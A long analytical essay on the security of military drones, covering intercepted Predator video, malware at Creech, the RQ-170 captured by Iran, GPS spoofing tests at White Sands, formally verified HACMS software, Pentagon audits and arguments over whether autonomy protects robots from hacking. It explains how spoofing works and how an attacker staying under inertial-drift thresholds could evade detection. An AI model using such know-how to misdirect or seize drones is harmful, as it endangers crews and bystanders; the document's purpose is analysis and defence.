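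The computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) notes that equipment for encrypting video was uncommon when the Predator appeared in the mid-1990s, and would probably have made the aircraft heavier and more expensive. Once the military had bought many ground stations designed for unencrypted video, it had to keep using them. Bellovin also describes a choice between a simple scheme for encryption keys, which the enemy could defeat by capturing one ground station, and a complicated one, which would give busy soldiers more work.

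The two writers nevertheless disagree. Bellovin calls the interceptions "a shocking breach of security". Schneier thinks that leaving the video open was "almost certainly the right decision", because someone intercepting random video without context would learn little, while soldiers who lost the picture could be in real trouble. He blames the NSA for offering only encryption strong enough to keep out the Soviet Union, when lighter encryption, with keys a soldier could carry in a back pocket, would have kept out insurgents.

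Before Ansariya, the Israelis had believed something close to Schneier's argument about context, and they were wrong. But Hezbollah had a special unit watching the drones over its own territory, and the drones kept returning to one quiet stretch of coast. An Iraqi militant looking through video of large cities would usually have had much less context. Schneier's argument could therefore hold for most of the video, but not for the few hours that mattered most.

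CBS News' *Mullen* reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking American officer, said the interceptions had caused no significant military damage. That may be true, but it would be hard to know, because if a militant recognised his own house on the screen and left, the soldiers who arrived later would have found an empty house, as they often did. Wynne pointed to a slower harm, in which an enemy who kept the recordings "could essentially go to school on archived footage" and learn how American forces worked.

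### The slow repair

In December 2009 an anonymous defense official told reporters that the breach was "an old issue that's been addressed", according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (2009). But the Air Force's own plan, published that July, did not expect to finish encrypting the drones' video until 2014, as Route Fifty's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009) reports. The job involved at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations. Crewed aircraft had the same problem. An Air Force officer quoted in ABC News' *Hacked Drones* said that almost every fighter, bomber and surveillance aircraft in the war zone sent video to the same type of portable receiver. Until the conversion was finished, most of the equipment would have to handle both encrypted and unencrypted video so that no soldiers lost their feeds.

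Officials said they upgraded the most threatened areas first, but by October 2012 the military had encrypted only 30 to 50 percent of the drone video, according to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012), which cites Wired magazine's Danger Room blog. This was almost four years after the discovery of the first laptop. The main obstacle was weight, since fitting an encryption box often meant removing something else from the aircraft. The Americans had cancelled the Pueblo's keys in a day, but they were changing keys on machines that already encrypted, while the drone video had no encryption to begin with.

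### Malware at Creech

The people who flew Predators and the larger Reapers over Afghanistan and Iraq worked in ground cockpits, many of them at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. On 7 October 2011 Wired reported that a virus had infected the cockpits' computers, recorded the pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. MPR News' *Computer virus hits military drone program* (2011), which carries the Associated Press's summary, adds that missions continued, that nobody had confirmed any loss of secret data and that specialists did not know whether the infection was deliberate.

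The Air Force replied five days later in a statement reprinted in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). It said that the 24th Air Force, its network defence unit, had found the malware on 15 September on portable hard drives that staff used to carry information between computers. The Air Force described the malware as a common nuisance and a credential stealer, which collects login names and passwords, and denied that it was a keylogger. It also said that control of the aircraft "was never in question". Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) pointed out that the statement did not say whether the malware was gone.

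The accounts also differ on who found the virus. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, reported that officials at Creech knew about it for two weeks without telling the 24th Air Force, which learned of it from Danger Room. The Air Force says that the 24th found the malware and told Creech. Both can hardly be true, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in its version. More importantly, nobody has reported that the malware moved a drone or interrupted a flight.

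F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) suggests that removable storage carried the virus over from a network with outside connections. The military had suspended the use of memory sticks in 2008, but crews still had to move information, and Creech had approved removable drives for that purpose. An enemy might therefore be able to reach a drone's controls through an infected drive, without touching the radio link. There is no evidence that any enemy did this at Creech.

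### The stealth drone that came down in Iran

In early December 2011 Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American surveillance drone whose flying-wing shape makes it hard to detect on radar. It had come down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside Iran. American officials first said that forces in Afghanistan had lost control of a drone on a mission over the west of the country, then acknowledged that it belonged to the CIA. On 8 December Iranian television showed a largely intact aircraft with a dent in its left wing and banners covering its underside.

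The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published on 15 December, gives the most detailed Iranian account. Its source was an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists jammed the radio link to its operators, which put the drone on autopilot. They then sent it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, they had chosen a landing place at almost the same altitude as the base, but a difference of a few metres damaged the drone's belly. He said this was why the banners were there. He also said they had learned the technique partly from less advanced American drones that had come down earlier.

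The engineer said that his colleagues never had to break into the drone's control signals. If so, this report would class the incident as jamming, then misdirection, then capture, although the Monitor's headline calls it a hijacking. Jamming would have made the Americans' encryption of the control signals irrelevant, because no commands were reaching the drone.

American officials blamed a malfunction. David Deptula, a retired general who had overseen the Air Force's drone programme, told the television series *Nova* in 2013 that the aircraft had a problem and landed where it wasn't supposed to. Unnamed officials claimed that it had broken into three pieces and that the Iranians had put it back together and painted it for the cameras.

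The next day, The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* set out several difficulties that outside experts found in the engineer's story. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, which Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh thought its air defences could not do. It would then have had to jam signals at high altitude for a long time and replace the encrypted military navigation signal with a false one that the drone accepted. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, dismissed the idea of beating the encryption as "just Buck Rogers stuff". He also wondered why anyone with such a weapon would tell a newspaper about it.

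Some of these objections have answers. Iran had recently acquired a Russian electronic warfare system, the Avtobaza, which might have detected the drone by its radio transmissions, without using radar. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought Iran might have managed the operation with Russian or Chinese help, perhaps by exploiting a mistake in how the drone's designers had applied the encryption. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) said the claim "isn't implausible" but that the job was much harder than Iran made it sound. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubted the story.

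American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, not by satellite. Instruments inside the aircraft measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate its position from a known starting point. This requires no outside signal that an enemy could jam or imitate, so if the drone relied on it alone, the Iranian engineer's story cannot be right. But small errors build up over a long flight, and designers commonly use satellite positions to correct them. A false position might then get in through the correction. How far it could pull the aircraft off course would depend on how much weight the computer gave each source, which the United States has not published for the RQ-170.

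The condition of the aircraft doesn't establish why it came down either. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that a drone with a failed engine or failed navigation would not have come down in one piece, so the cause had to be an electronic attack or a fault in the control system. Most of the experts who spoke to the Monitor thought it more likely that the drone had failed and glided to a rough landing. The hidden underside is as consistent with that as with the engineer's claim that an altitude error of a few metres damaged it on landing. It is also possible that Iran cut the radio link, as at least one American source conceded it could have, and that something on board then went wrong without any false signals.

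The full Iranian account is the less likely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. It requires several difficult steps to have worked, and it comes from an anonymous man on the side that wanted the credit. American officials also had an interest in their account. Their first statement described a CIA drone as a military one, and they never explained what the malfunction was. The drone's flight data, or an Iranian recording of the signals sent that day, could probably settle the question, but neither government has released such evidence.

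### What Iran did with it

President Obama asked for the drone back. Hossein Salami, a Revolutionary Guard general, said that nobody returns spying equipment to the country it came from, and an Iranian company offered to send Obama a toy version. Dick Cheney, the former vice president, argued that the United States should have bombed the drone as soon as it came down. That would have kept the aircraft out of Iran's hands, but it would have meant an air strike inside a country with which the United States was not at war. According to the engineer, the Iranians who reached the drone knew that it might be rigged to destroy itself, but they "were so excited they could not stay away".

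In April 2012 the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have extracted all the drone's data. In February 2013 they released video that supposedly came from its memory, including a landing at Kandahar in Afghanistan, and a commander said that everything on board was "fully decoded". If the video is genuine, the drone carried at least some recordings that its owners had failed to erase or protect, but that doesn't mean Iran could read the rest. American officials doubted that there was much to find, because the designers had built in precautions in case the drone malfunctioned.

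In May 2014 Iranian television showed what it called a reproduction of the RQ-170, but people familiar with the original design told USNI News it was a mock-up that could not fly. Iran reported test-flying a copy that November. In 2016 it presented two aircraft of the same general shape, the full-size Simorgh and the Saeqeh, which is about 60 percent as large and can carry weapons.

On 10 February 2018 one of these drones flew into Israeli airspace, and an Israeli aircraft shot it down. Israeli media identified it as a Saeqeh that owed much of its design to the RQ-170, and Tomer Bar, an Israeli Air Force general, called it quite advanced and said that it imitated Western technology. So an American design was used against an American ally about six years after the RQ-170 was lost. But no public evidence shows that Iran reproduced the materials or sensors that made the RQ-170 worth sending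 over Iran. The flying-wing outline is the easiest part to copy, and some early versions of the Saeqeh lacked the original's front air intake.

After capturing a ScanEagle, a much smaller American surveillance drone, Iran also copied it and called its version the Yasir. An army that wants to build its own drones probably gains more from capturing a small, simple one, because an ordinary factory can reproduce more of it.

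### After 2011

The clearest change was that Israel and the United States gradually extended encryption from a few special systems to ordinary drone video. Improvements in navigation security are harder to credit to these events, because the Air Force had awarded two $47 million contracts to better protect navigation against electronic attack in September 2011, more than two months before Iran displayed the RQ-170. The flights went on, and within days of the broadcast Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said the United States would "absolutely" continue its drone campaign over Iran.

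After the loss, David Aitel, who ran a computer security company, told The Christian Science Monitor that the "nightmare scenario" was an armed drone being taken over and used against friendly troops or an embassy. No case from these years is a proven instance of an armed drone firing on its owners. The militants in Iraq could watch the Predators' video but not control the aircraft, the malware at Creech did not control any aircraft, and the Iranian engineer claimed only to have made a surveillance drone land in Iran. The heaviest loss of life was at Ansariya, where the enemy had probably only watched the drone's video.

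## What tests showed about seizing and protecting drones, 2012 to 2018

The dispute over the RQ-170 rested on claims by people with a stake in the answer. Tests are better evidence, because whoever runs one knows what both the attacker and the machine did. Three sets of test results became public between 2012 and 2018. University researchers pushed a drone off its position with false satellite signals. Hackers working for the Pentagon attacked two drones before and after engineers rebuilt the software. Government auditors reviewed five years of reports from the military's testers.

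### How a receiver works out where it is

Satellite navigation works by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time at which it sent the signal. A receiver compares that time with its own clock, multiplies the delay by the speed of light and gets a distance. Three distances would be enough to fix a point near the ground if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, though, and an error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to every distance. So the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and needs at least four satellites. For each satellite i it has one equation:

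ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position (three numbers), c the speed of light and b the clock error.

These equations don't show where a signal came from. If someone transmits a full set of false signals that fit together, the receiver solves the equations as usual and gets a false x. A single false signal among genuine ones is easier to catch, because with five or more satellites the distances no longer fit any one point.

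The equations also show what happens when an enemy repeats genuine signals, as the British did with German radio beacons. Because the repeater adds the same delay to every signal, the receiver calculates the position of the repeater's antenna as its own, and the extra delay ends up in b. A precise clock is a defence because a receiver with one could notice that b had suddenly grown.

In 2012 the civilian signals of GPS, the American satellite network, were neither encrypted nor authenticated. They are also very weak when they arrive, so a stronger false signal, known as spoofing, easily overpowers them (Taylor, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*). Jamming drowns them out with noise. The owner can notice jamming because the receiver stops giving a position, but a spoofed receiver appears to work normally.

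### The drone at White Sands

Todd Humphreys, who ran a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, did not believe that Iran had spoofed the RQ-170, because the drone probably had access to encrypted military signals. But Iran's claim made his team curious about drones that had only civilian signals. Many such drones would soon be flying, because in February 2012 Congress told the aviation authorities to prepare for civilian drones in American airspace by 2015.

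The Department of Homeland Security offered to let outside groups run tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from the university's wireless research group, the team had to bring all its own equipment, including the drone it would attack. It chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 uncrewed helicopter of a type used by police. The university let the team rehearse in its football stadium.

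*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test on 19 June in which a drone hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. (Other accounts round this distance up to half a mile or a kilometre.) The false signals closely matched the genuine ones at first, so the receiver switched to them without an obvious jump. They then indicated that the drone was rising. The autopilot was set to hold the drone's position, so it compensated by descending. A safety pilot took over just in time to prevent a crash.

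The researchers called this hijacking, but it was misdirection, because the drone went on following its owner's order to hover.

The descent is surprising because the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter, not satellite navigation. Its software combined readings from several sensors using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where the aircraft should be next and then corrects the prediction with new measurements. The prediction used the satellite receiver's reading of vertical speed, so the false climb still affected the drone's estimate of its height. A designer who checked only how the drone measured height would have concluded that it was safe from this attack.

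The team could control the drone in three dimensions for a short time, but acknowledged that to steer it precisely they would have needed to know its true position to within metres at every moment, predict how the autopilot would react, and estimate where the drone was trying to go. Making a drone crash was much easier than landing it intact, which the Iranian engineer said his colleagues had done.

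The conditions also favoured the attackers, who owned the drone, had told it to hover and knew where it was. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as taking over "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The drone's maker said that its mode for flying without GPS was off during the test, while the team wrote that the drone was in its "stock" configuration. Both may be true if buyers had to turn the mode on themselves. The test showed what could happen to a drone without that protection, but provides little evidence about one that had it.

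WIRED's *Drone Hijacking* (2012) reports that the team's device cost about $1,000, but its software took four years to develop. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build something similar with a year's work. They thought it was beyond the average hacker and far harder than building a jammer. An army with an electronic warfare branch could easily assign one specialist to the work for a year.

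The team planned to try a moving drone from 10 kilometres away the next year, SecurityWeek reported. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) then worked out the theory. Its strategy for steering a moving drone relied on a simple model of how the drone would respond, and real autopilots vary. *Drones in Distress* (2019) summarises the work as distinguishing overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries not to set off the receiver's alarms. A covert attacker has to track the target accurately and control the false signal closely. Even an alarm that an expert can evade therefore helps defenders, because the expert must know more about where the drone is.

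### Catching a false signal

Encrypted military signals give the strongest protection. They contain a code that nobody can generate without the key, and Shepard and colleagues call them "incredibly difficult to spoof". An enemy can still jam them. If the designers programmed the drone to fall back on civilian signals when it loses the military ones, the enemy can then spoof those. Some experts suggested that the Iranian story could be true if this happened. Encryption also requires a key in every receiver, and an enemy may capture a receiver with the key inside.

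New military GPS receivers have been slow to arrive. In June 2024 SpaceNews reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, had again found long-standing problems with the GPS ground control system and receiving equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) records that the second generation of military receivers was unfinished after a five-year rapid development effort and was moved to a different programme for completion.

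A satellite can authenticate civilian navigation signals without making them secret by adding a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the satellite's operator can produce. In 2012 the American proposals to do this had no dedicated funding and would have left about five minutes between checks on each signal. Europe's Galileo satellites began to offer signed navigation messages as a regular service in July 2025. An enemy can still repeat genuine signals, so the receiver also has to check their timing.

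Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false signals from a single transmitter all come from the same direction. A receiver with several antennas can detect this difference, and can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. But extra antennas cost money, add weight and take up space, all of which are limited on small drones. A single-antenna method of detecting false signals, under development at Cornell University in 2012, would probably have made receivers several times more expensive.

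Receivers can also check the signal itself for suspicious features. A simple power meter detects an attacker who drowns out the satellites, but not one whose signal is only slightly stronger than theirs. Other checks look for the distortion that appears when a false signal overlaps with a genuine one. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving, so these checks either raise false alarms or miss real attacks. Software could be trained to tell the two apart, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists as difficulties a shortage of realistic training data, the limited computing power on small drones and the problem of validating such a detector in real flight. It also suggests that drones flying together could compare their positions, and that a drone should change how it flies when there are signs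 of spoofing.

The cheapest check for false satellite signals uses equipment that most drones already have. An inertial unit calculates position by measuring turns and changes of speed, without any outside signal, so a false satellite signal can't affect it directly. However, its error grows over time. In a good unit, for example, the error might grow by up to one nautical mile (1,852 metres) an hour, or about 0.5 metres a second. The drone compares the satellite position with the inertial one and raises an alarm when they differ by more than this drift could explain.

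| | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference that drift alone could explain | 0.3 km | 1.9 km | 3.7 km |
| False pull of 0.4 m/s | 0.2 km | 1.4 km | 2.9 km |
| False pull of 2 m/s | 1.2 km | 7.2 km | 14.4 km |

The faster pull sets off the alarm early, but the slower one never does, because it is indistinguishable from the drone's own inertial error. An enemy who stays just under the limit can therefore move the drone by up to about 3.7 kilometres in two hours. That could put a patrol over the wrong village or on the wrong side of a border, but it is not enough to bring a drone down at a distant enemy airfield. At this rate, a shift of 140 miles, the distance from Kashmar to the edge of Iran, would take about five days. A working check of this kind on the RQ-170 would therefore have ruled out the Iranian engineer's account.

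The example makes false satellite positions look easier to detect than they often are. Small drones carry much cheaper inertial units, whose errors grow far faster, so the check has to tolerate larger disagreements and an attacker can push the drone further off course without being noticed. Many drones also use satellite positions to correct the inertial unit, so a slightly false position will make the two agree more closely than they should. A second inertial calculation that never receives these corrections avoids this problem, but it drifts more.

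Shepard and colleagues recommended that civilian drones over 18 pounds be required to either withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory. They also wanted drones to be able to keep flying without GPS, because a drone that detects a false signal still needs another way to navigate. The Hornet Mini weighed about 10 pounds, so it would have been exempt.

### Software with a proof

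The drone's software at White Sands worked as designed, but attackers often take over a machine by exploiting a software mistake that its designers never noticed. In 2012 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether engineers could build vehicles without such mistakes.

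Engineers usually look for mistakes in a program by running it on many inputs and seeing whether it fails, but they cannot test every possible input. If a drone accepts messages of 32 bytes, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible messages, a number with 78 digits. A mathematical proof can cover them all by showing that the program will always either reject a message or store it in the space meant for it. Engineers write this claim as a theorem about the code and then write a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step.

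The best-known product of this method is seL4, a kernel, or operating system core, that controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which can exchange data. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The first directly verified kernel, Kit, had about 300 lines. The seL4 proofs show that the code does what its specification requires, and that it keeps programs apart unless the designers have allowed them to communicate.

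HACMS used two aircraft, a small quadcopter that all the researchers could work on and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each had one computer for flying and another for communicating with the ground. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, explain that the Little Bird's original communications software ran on Linux and had 87,000 lines of code, far too much to prove correct. The team put seL4 underneath and divided the computer into compartments. One held the code that handled commands, much of which the engineers rewrote in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in another compartment, where a break-in would do limited harm.

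In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher, the programme's first manager, compares this to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. She reports that the researchers proved the whole system was free of memory errors, could not be harmed by malformed or unauthenticated messages, and would act on authenticated ones.

A team of professional hackers attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. At the start they took over the quadcopter easily, partly because its radio link was unencrypted, and broke into the Little Bird within an hour. For the later tests they had the source code, the design documents and a place in the design meetings, and they could run their own programs in the Linux compartment with full administrator rights. They found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

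The Little Bird also faced two attacks in flight, with a safety pilot aboard. One came from an infected maintenance device in a USB socket, like the removable drives suspected at Creech. The other simulated a supplier tampering with the camera software and tried to change the helicopter's route. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) says that the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight, which the compartments were designed to protect.

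This is strong evidence, even though most of the published accounts come from people who worked on the programme. The attackers had far more information than an enemy would normally get, and the same team had broken into the earlier versions. Their final report called the aircraft resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the developers of seL4, reported that nobody succeeded. His announcement does not give how many people tried or how long they had, so it is weaker evidence than the original tests.

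### What the proofs left out

In McKenna (2017), *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, Darren Cofer, one of the team's leaders, said that the proofs showed the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". His own paper is more careful. It assumes that an authorised user may give any order, including one to crash, and concedes that if an attacker can impersonate such a user, "no straightforward mitigation is possible." The proofs would therefore not have protected a HACMS helicopter from an enemy with stolen keys, which an insider could have sold just as John Walker sold the keys to the KW-7.

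The paper also accepts that nobody can prevent jamming. The designers could require only that a drone follow its owners' plan for what to do if it loses its radio link.

False sensor signals are a bigger gap. Like the Hornet Mini, the quadcopter had an extended Kalman filter, whose code the team generated in Ivory. That protects the filter against memory errors, but it still computes a wrong position from false measurements. None of the properties on Fisher's list would have stopped the quadcopter from descending at White Sands.

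A proof about software also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many common processors that let programs read data they should not have been able to reach. A proof about messages does not protect a robot from someone who has captured it and can connect instruments to its chips.

The Little Bird's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the communications computer shielded it from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. Even software proven to meet its specification can be unsafe if the engineers left out a necessary requirement.

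### An hour to get in

While HACMS was rebuilding two aircraft, other Pentagon testers were attacking weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing had weaknesses that could stop the weapons doing their job. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day, similar to what happened with the original Little Bird. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found that nobody had changed the default passwords on commercial software, and looked them up online.

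One test team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another rebooted a system during a test, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. A third worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. In one system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but people had stopped looking at it because it was always red.

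Weaknesses found in tests were not always repaired. One programme had fixed only one of 20 problems from an earlier test, and the testers used the others to take control again. Repairs to weapons are slow partly for good reasons. A faulty software update in an aircraft can kill people, and officials from one programme said that testing an update properly could take months, although they were supposed to install updates within 21 days.

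For security reasons, GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many were drones. Its examples came from individual systems, and some of the flaws may have been fixed before the weapons entered service. One official objected that the time needed to guess a password means little, since a determined enemy could spend months on it. But the tests probably understated the problem. Most lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. In at least one case, testers could not attack the contractor networks that the weapon used, and security concerns kept one team from using classified networks as a way in.

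Many programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure, and some complained that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers and the NSA answered that real enemies have more time and money than testers do, and that inside information makes up for the difference. This reasoning follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which HACMS applied from the beginning by giving its attackers full information about the system.

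Software proved correct would have helped with only part of what GAO found. Dividing systems into compartments could have stopped testers who got in from moving through the whole system. But someone who logs in with a guessed password looks like an authorised user, and the HACMS proofs assumed that authorised users could do as they liked. Some programmes had not changed their default passwords, which takes much less work than proving a kernel correct.

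### The audits and proofs of 2025 and 2026

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. Fewer major programmes than the year before had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments before the milestones where the results would be most useful. Among programmes on the fast track for new weapons, only four of 19 had done so or planned to, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Some others planned to test later, when flaws are harder to fix.

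Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every request for access, even one from inside its own network. Some explained that their weapon had no network connection. GAO had already warned against this reasoning in 2018, because attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers. The reasoning would be especially weak for a drone, which usually depends on a radio link.

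These figures count assessments and plans, not break-ins, so they cannot show whether the weapons themselves have become easier or harder to hack since 2018. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, is responsible for finding that out, but it has shrunk since the defense secretary ordered it to cut staff in May 2025. GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Two years earlier, the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

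DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) presents the office's changes as a way to test earlier and avoid duplication, which could help if testers find flaws while they are cheap to fix. But DOT&E also reports that it has too little data to judge how well the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyberattack. If testers can't yet judge this for the military's hacking specialists, they are unlikely to know much more about ordinary drones.

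Proved software is now used outside the laboratory. DARPA (2025) says that the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government, the defence industry and commercial companies have adopted them. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on the seL4 kernel, cites a 2024 talk on seL4's role in the vehicles of the Chinese carmaker NIO. These examples do not show that most military drones have such protection.

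Proofs have not spread further mainly because of their cost. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) concludes that they can eliminate whole classes of mistakes in small, critical components, but at substantial expense, because experts have had to write them by hand. Language models may lower that cost. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies them to writing proofs about seL4, a task that suits them well because the proof checker rejects any faulty proof. Engineers still have to specify what a robot must never do, and no such checker exists for that specification. If they don't forbid the robot to follow a false satellite signal, the proofs won't prevent it from doing so.

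## Does autonomy protect a robot or expose it? The argument since 2012

Jamming, false satellite signals and stolen radio keys work against a robot because it depends on signals from outside. One response is to build a robot that needs none. In a 2016 World Economic Forum essay, the roboticist Jonathan Roberts argues that robots that neither need nor use outside communications "should be immune to hacking once deployed on their missions". Critics answer that a robot that operates without a person needs far more software, which gives an enemy more to attack.

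The two sides are partly talking about different properties, isolation and autonomy. Isolation closes the radio route, but an isolated robot needs autonomy to be of any use, and autonomy brings extra software.

### What a robot gains by cutting the link

Stolen radio keys are useless against a robot that has no receiver. If the robot also has no transmitter, an enemy can't watch its video or locate it by its signal. The method the Iranian engineer described for the RQ-170 would not have worked on a drone that flew its whole mission by inertial instruments and pictures of the ground.

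Armies also want robots that can keep working under jamming. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that some people see jamming as an argument for autonomous weapons, because an arsenal that doesn't depend on communications is more resilient.

| Enemy's route | Robot steered by radio | Robot with no radio link |
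|---|---|---|
| Listening in | Possible if the encryption is weak or missing | Closed |
| Takeover by radio | Possible with stolen keys or a flaw in the link | Closed |
| Takeover through a supplier or maintenance equipment | Possible | Possible |
| Misdirection | Possible, but an operator may notice | Possible, with nobody watching |
| Capture | Exposes radio keys, maps and recordings | Exposes maps, recordings and everything the robot needs to finish the mission alone |

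Roberts's phrase "once deployed" doesn't cover the workshop, where somebody has to load the robot's map, mission and software. Malware can reach even a robot with no radio through an infected maintenance device, like the one the HACMS team plugged into its helicopter.

Few autonomous weapons are as isolated as the robot Roberts describes. A weapon that chooses its own targets may still have a radio link for reporting back, receiving updates or letting a supervisor stop it. Such a weapon has both the complex software and the link, so the argument from isolation does not apply to it.

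### Tricking a weapon without breaking in

An enemy can fool even a robot that has no radio, because the enemy controls much of what the robot's camera sees. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this passive hacking. His example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which many self-driving cars' vision systems read as a speed limit sign even though nobody has touched their software. Danks thinks some such trick will exist for any complex weapon, however well its designers protect the computer. For him, the only question is whether they can make the trick so hard to find that an enemy won't bother.

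Danks also describes tricks aimed at the people around the robot. Ordinary phishing gets a person to give away information, such as a password. Danks is concerned with a version in which the enemy gets the person to do something that damages the system. Cutting the robot's radio link does not prevent this.

Isolation also makes an attack harder to notice. Vignard asks how operators could know that a weapon out of contact was still working correctly. A robot that never reports cannot send security checks like those SOE's agents put in their messages. The paper gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years, and cites an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before they are found and fixed. The longer robots stay out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw in them. If their own army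 learns of the flaw during that time, it may be unable to repair them, call them back or shut them down.

Strange behaviour is also a poor warning. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, made a move so odd that experts called it "non-human", but it turned out to be good. Vignard points out that operators who get used to such surprises lose one way of telling that something is wrong.

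Danks warns that if robots have an off button as a safeguard, "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves". The button also needs a radio link, which the enemy could attack. An army could limit the damage by building robots that accept only two remote commands, to stop and to go home, so that an enemy with the keys could not make them shoot. But stopping a whole fleet in the middle of a battle would still be a major gain for the enemy. Danks prefers that a person look at the weapon and its surroundings before it starts and decide whether it should go at all. That suits a weapon that flies for a few minutes. It works much less well for one that circles for hours, because the scene may have changed completely by the time the weapon fires.

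### Klincewicz's argument from complexity

The most systematic case against autonomy on security grounds comes from Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*. Michał Klincewicz, a philosopher then at Humboldt University in Berlin, was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules before letting a robot fire. Robots do not panic, take revenge or disobey, so Arkin expected them to commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Klincewicz's reply has four premises:

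1. A robot that behaves ethically in war needs very complex software.
2. More complex software has more flaws.
3. Flaws let hackers in.
4. The harm from hacked weapons outweighs the gain from soldiers who never disobey.

He concludes that Arkin's moral case for these weapons fails and that the only workable way to limit the danger is never to deploy them.

**Ethical behaviour needs complex software.** Klincewicz bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a computer to consider what matters and ignore the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Klincewicz retells Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot is built to work out the side effects of its actions, and the bomb goes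 off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb also goes off while a third robot is identifying everything it can ignore. Arkin's governor would face a harder version of this problem in any town, and it would also have to recognise what is around it, including a fighter dressed as a civilian.

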